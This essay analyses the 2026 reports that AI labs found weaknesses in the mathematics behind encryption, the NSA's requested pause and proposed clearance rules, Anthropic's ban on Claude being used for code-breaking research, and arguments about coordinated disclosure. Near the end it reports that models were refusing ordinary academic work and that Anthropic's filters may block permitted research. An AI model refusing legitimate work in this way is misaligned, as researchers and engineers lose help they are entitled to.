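In July Anthropic was still publishing such work. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how one of the company's models, Claude Mythos Preview, had found better attacks on two algorithms. One was HAWK, a new method of signing digital messages that was intended to withstand quantum computers. The other was a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use. The model had already found programming mistakes in encryption software. Programmers can correct those with an update, but a flaw in an algorithm affects every program that uses it, however well written.

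The labs' later findings did concern encryption in everyday use. VandeHei reported that over the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken it, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause.

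VandeHei could not tell whether all three companies had agreed. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that they had, and Geo News also ran the 6 December story as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Anthropic had been in a holding pattern since October, according to one source, and Google's cryptography research had almost stopped in November. The Information revealed OpenAI's pause on 30 November, but nobody has reported when it began. According to Grubbs, the Financial Times added on 4 December that the NSA wanted any further work confined to small teams cooperating with the agency. Some of the research may therefore have continued in secret.

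On 2 December the NSA publicly urged the operators of national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics that researchers think even a quantum computer could not defeat. Eight companies, including Apple, Amazon and the three labs, called for a faster move the same day (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that he had been briefed on something he could not fully describe. He advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography could be at risk. These methods protect most web traffic, online banking and card payments.

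Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) gave the fullest official account three days later in a joint statement. They said that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some encryption. The weaknesses had always existed, did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had reported them promptly and consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. Both companies now planned to replace their own encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

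Parts of the statement read like an objection to a pause, though it does not mention one. The companies wrote that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that "American labs are not the only research labs".

### The rules the NSA was weighing

Reuters' sources described three possible rules. People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. The NSA would be the first to see any significant findings from AI-backed code-breaking. Companies would have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption algorithms. Reuters noted that the government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science, and that the rules would be the strictest American controls on cryptography since the 1990s.

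The NSA had shown the proposals to the companies but not to the public. Reuters could not determine whether the proposals would be formal requirements, how the government would impose them, which agency would enforce them or how widely they would apply. The NSA would have no obvious legal basis for them unless the companies did the work under a government contract.

A pause that companies accept voluntarily needs no legal basis, which also makes it hard to challenge. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech the officials dislike. A researcher might argue that the June export order turned the NSA's later request into a threat, but would have to prove it, probably with evidence that only the companies and the government have. No company has publicly complained of coercion.

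The clearance rule would also delay cryptographers from starting work. Top Secret clearances have recently taken about eight months on average, so a cryptographer who applied in December 2026 could start in August 2027, by which time Anthropic and OpenAI expect to have replaced their own encryption.

VandeHei also reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased models, which he likened to a secret regulatory regime. He did not name the models or give the reasons. If he is right, officials have used the supposedly voluntary testing framework to refuse models, and the public cannot count the refusals. He still thought the government's handling of the encryption findings was sensible.

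### What the NSA and Anthropic did next

On 8 December the NSA replied that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). It said it was defending the labs against foreign intelligence services that target "their models, research, and people" (Lotz, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*, 2026) and advancing research that improves national security. But it did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research (DiMolfetta, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, 2026). The denial and the reports could both be accurate if the work had moved to the small teams.

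The same day, Anthropic banned customers from using Claude to develop new or improved ways of breaking widely used cryptography, or to solve the mathematical problems that cryptography depends on. The NSA had proposed a similar limit. The ban took effect immediately, according to CBS News' *Anthropic bars Claude from being used to crack encryption*. It covers post-quantum methods as well as older ones and applies even to security professionals Anthropic has vetted, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Anthropic to stop users from developing new or improved code-breaking methods* (2026). Anthropic has not said whether the NSA asked for the ban.

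Customers may still add encryption to an app or look for bugs in encryption code. Anthropic expects its new filters to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions with its Opus model, or less than about one in 17,000, according to *Anthropic bans Claude from developing new ways to break encryption* (Constantin, 2026). But hardly any of Claude's users are cryptographers, so the filters could stop nearly everyone who uses the model to study new attacks and still affect fewer sessions than that. Anthropic also warned that the filters might block permitted work, including the design of new encryption and research in number theory.

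Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wanted Congress to go further, proposing that private companies should not have AI designed to break encryption, according to Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law*. He also suggested that by 2029 or 2030 the most powerful AI computing might belong in a national laboratory. Smith's proposal would give the government control of the capability, whereas Anthropic's ban is a policy the company can change at will.

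### Why the government might want control

Replacing encryption takes years. Two computers can use a new method only if both support it, and many older devices cannot be updated. In 2022 the Biden administration set 2035 as the target for moving federal systems to post-quantum methods. Publishing a practical attack before most people had switched would put bank records, medical files and private messages at risk, and no single company could issue a fix.

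Delay has some value even after the switch to new encryption. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now, to decrypt once they can. New encryption doesn't protect messages that a foreign service has already stored, but if that service learns the attack five years later, many of the secrets in those messages will be out of date.

A pause also addresses officials' fear of Chinese theft, because a lab that has not looked for weaknesses in encryption has no findings to steal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, supports government control but thinks the pause protects less than it seems to. The labs were putting far more effort into improving their models than into breaking encryption, and the models keep improving during the pause. A spy who stole a model's weights could use the model to look for the weaknesses.

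Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted the government's authority in a podcast broadcast on 6 December. He called cryptography a huge national security issue and said the government was right to decide "who sees what when". He also pointed out that people who design new algorithms must look for attacks on them, which may also work against older algorithms. The government therefore cannot control research into attacks without controlling much of the research into defences. Altman took this as a reason for companies to work more closely with the government. Such a partnership would include OpenAI but probably not most academic cryptographers.

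### Two months out of ninety days

One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months and that, by some estimates, Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If Anthropic would have found a weakness on 1 November without a pause, a Chinese lab 90 days behind would find it on 30 January, giving defenders 90 days' warning. If Anthropic instead stopped for 60 days and then resumed at its old pace, it would find the weakness on 31 December, leaving 30 days' warning. With a pause of more than 90 days, the Chinese lab would find it first.

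Other estimates of the lag are longer. The cryptocurrency investor Nic Carter, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects Chinese models to make the same discoveries six to nine months later. Mowshowitz guesses closer to 12 months. The table also shows when a Chinese lab would match what Anthropic knew when it stopped, taking 10 October as the start of the pause.

| Chinese lag | Warning left after a 60-day pause | Chinese lab matches Anthropic's October results |
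|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 30 days | 8 January 2027 |
| 6 months | 4 months | 10 April 2027 |
| 9 months | 7 months | 10 July 2027 |
| 12 months | 10 months | 10 October 2027 |

Anthropic and OpenAI are moving unusually fast to replace their own encryption and plan to finish by the end of June 2027. With a lag of six months or less, a Chinese lab would know about the October weaknesses before they finished. Even a 12-month lag would leave most banks and government departments exposed.

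These figures assume that the Chinese lab works as hard on encryption as Anthropic did. It may not, and the estimates of the lag describe only models' general abilities. But the events of December made weaknesses easier to find. Rivals now know that they exist, and Google and Mozilla have since announced that they are dropping a form of elliptic-curve cryptography, which suggests where to look. Officials could hardly have avoided giving a hint like this, because they had to tell people what to replace.

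The American labs may also have lost less than 60 days of progress. If the small teams are still working with the NSA, the pause is only partial. Better models may let the labs catch up quickly when they resume, although Mowshowitz worries that several weaknesses would then emerge at almost the same time.

Theft could still justify a pause. Suppose that without one, spies have a probability *q* of stealing each finding as soon as a lab makes it, leaving defenders no head start. With a 90-day lag, the average warning is then 90 × (1 − *q*) days. If the labs used a 60-day pause to make theft impossible, defenders would get 30 days every time, which is better only if *q* is more than two-thirds. With a lag of seven months, Epoch AI's average since 2023, the pause would help if *q* were above about 29%. The real thresholds are higher because no lab could make theft impossible in 60 days. If the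 labs don't improve their security during the pause, it only postpones the risk.

The value of the warning depends on which encryption methods the labs would have studied. The NSA has already told people to replace RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography as fast as they can, so another weakness in either would change few plans. A weakness in a post-quantum method would change many more, because companies are about to adopt these methods widely.

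In 2022, two cryptographers in Belgium broke SIKE, a candidate for the US post-quantum standards, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. If they had been forbidden to look for flaws, the government might have adopted it. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published results on lattices, the mathematics behind several of the new standards. One was a quantum attack that would need astronomical resources to threaten systems now in use, according to *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). Engineers use such results to set safety margins. Eight days later, Anthropic barred its customers from looking for more such results.

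A pause is therefore easiest to defend if it covers only the old methods, ends well before rivals catch up and gives the labs time to improve their security. Public reports do not show that the current pause meets any of these conditions.

### Rivals, defenders and foreign authors

Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign AI companies would freely do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. Mowshowitz answers that governments have restricted some mathematics for decades, largely with success. Soghoian's argument also doesn't show that the effort would fail, because a delay can help even if the monopoly eventually ends. But the delay has to last until the old encryption is replaced, and on most of the estimates above it would not.

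Goldwasser, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, makes the related argument that people trust an encryption method because many experts have tried to break it and failed, so less research means less reason for trust. She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which *Fortune* disclosed alongside the article. The history of SHA-1, a widely used method for checking that nobody has altered a file, supports her argument. Chinese researchers announced a theoretical attack on it in 2005, and nobody publicly carried out a full one until 2017. Open research gave defenders 12 years' warning, though many took most of that time to switch to another method.

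Grubbs's fear of NSA control over academic work goes back to the disputes of the 1970s, but he is more worried about defenders' access to the models. Frontier models could help engineers who are replacing weak encryption to find vulnerable systems and compare the alternatives. Colleagues had told him that their models were refusing ordinary academic work they would have helped with weeks earlier. He expects companies such as Google and Oracle to negotiate exceptions, while start-ups and independent researchers go without. The reports of refusals are early and come from one academic's contacts, but they fit Anthropic's warning that its filters may block legitimate research.

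Castro, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues that limits on finding vulnerabilities could leave businesses, consumers and the government itself more exposed. He also distrusts governments' motives, because Britain, Australia and Canada have all sought more power to make technology companies help them access private communications.

The NSA has a similar conflict of interest. If it sees a weakness first, it can use it to read foreign messages before anyone else can fix it. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published an NSA tool for exploiting a flaw in Windows. The agency had reportedly used the tool for more than five years before telling Microsoft about the flaw. A month later, the WannaCry attack used the same flaw and disrupted hospitals across England. Since then, a published White House charter has required several agencies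 to consider whether to disclose the flaws they know about. But the charter makes exceptions for information covered by agreements with partners, and those partners might include the AI labs.

Clearances would cause particular trouble for foreigners. One of Reuters' sources said that classification might bar some non-American cryptographers from reading their own work. Cryptography depends on foreigners more than most fields with military uses. Two Belgians designed AES, which the US government chose in an open competition, and Europeans helped to design the main US post-quantum standards. The government would be asking some of these designers to stop testing methods they had invented.

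### Secrecy with an end date

Most of the critics accept that some findings should stay secret for a while. Security researchers already have a procedure for this called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the people who can fix it, and they all keep it secret until an agreed date while the fix is under way. The finder then publishes the details so that others can check the fix and learn from the mistake. Google's security team normally allows 90 days. In 2017 Czech researchers gave the chipmaker Infineon about eight months to deal with a flaw in how its chips generated RSA keys, because the chips were already in identity cards and computers.

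The secrecy in coordinated disclosure covers one flaw, has an end date and doesn't stop anyone else from studying the same algorithm. The NSA's proposed clearances would instead cover a whole field, including weaknesses nobody has found yet, and Reuters mentioned no end date. The joint statement of 5 December falls between the two. The companies followed normal steps in coordinated disclosure by telling the government promptly, warning the public and withholding the details. But they gave no date for publishing those details, and by then they had reportedly stopped looking for other weaknesses.

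Goldwasser distinguishes caution about disclosing discoveries from slowing discovery itself. She would welcome closer coordination among the labs, national security agencies and the cryptographic research community, with time to assess a finding and protect the systems it affects. This would include academics, whom the reported NSA plan excludes unless they obtain clearances. Castro likewise wants the government to preserve open research and responsible disclosure.

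Coordinated disclosure would need changes to work for a weakness in the mathematics behind encryption. No single company maintains RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, so the finder cannot tell one company and wait for an update. Thousands of organisations would have to act, and they could not all keep the weakness secret for long. In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a fundamental flaw in the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Software companies prepared fixes in secret for months and released them together. Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate about the flaw for a month, but the details were public within about two weeks because people could tell from the fixes where to look.

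Ninety days would also be far too short when the fix is to replace encryption across the economy. The labs and the government could instead agree to publish once the most important systems had switched, or as soon as someone else found the same weakness, with a fixed deadline in case neither happened. Meanwhile, they could let a few independent cryptographers from several countries examine the findings under confidentiality agreements. A lab could also show that the danger was real by solving a public code-breaking challenge without revealing its method.

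Someone would have to settle disputes about the date. Authors could appeal under the 1980s voluntary review, but neither Reuters nor Axios mentioned a right of appeal in reporting on the 2026 proposals.
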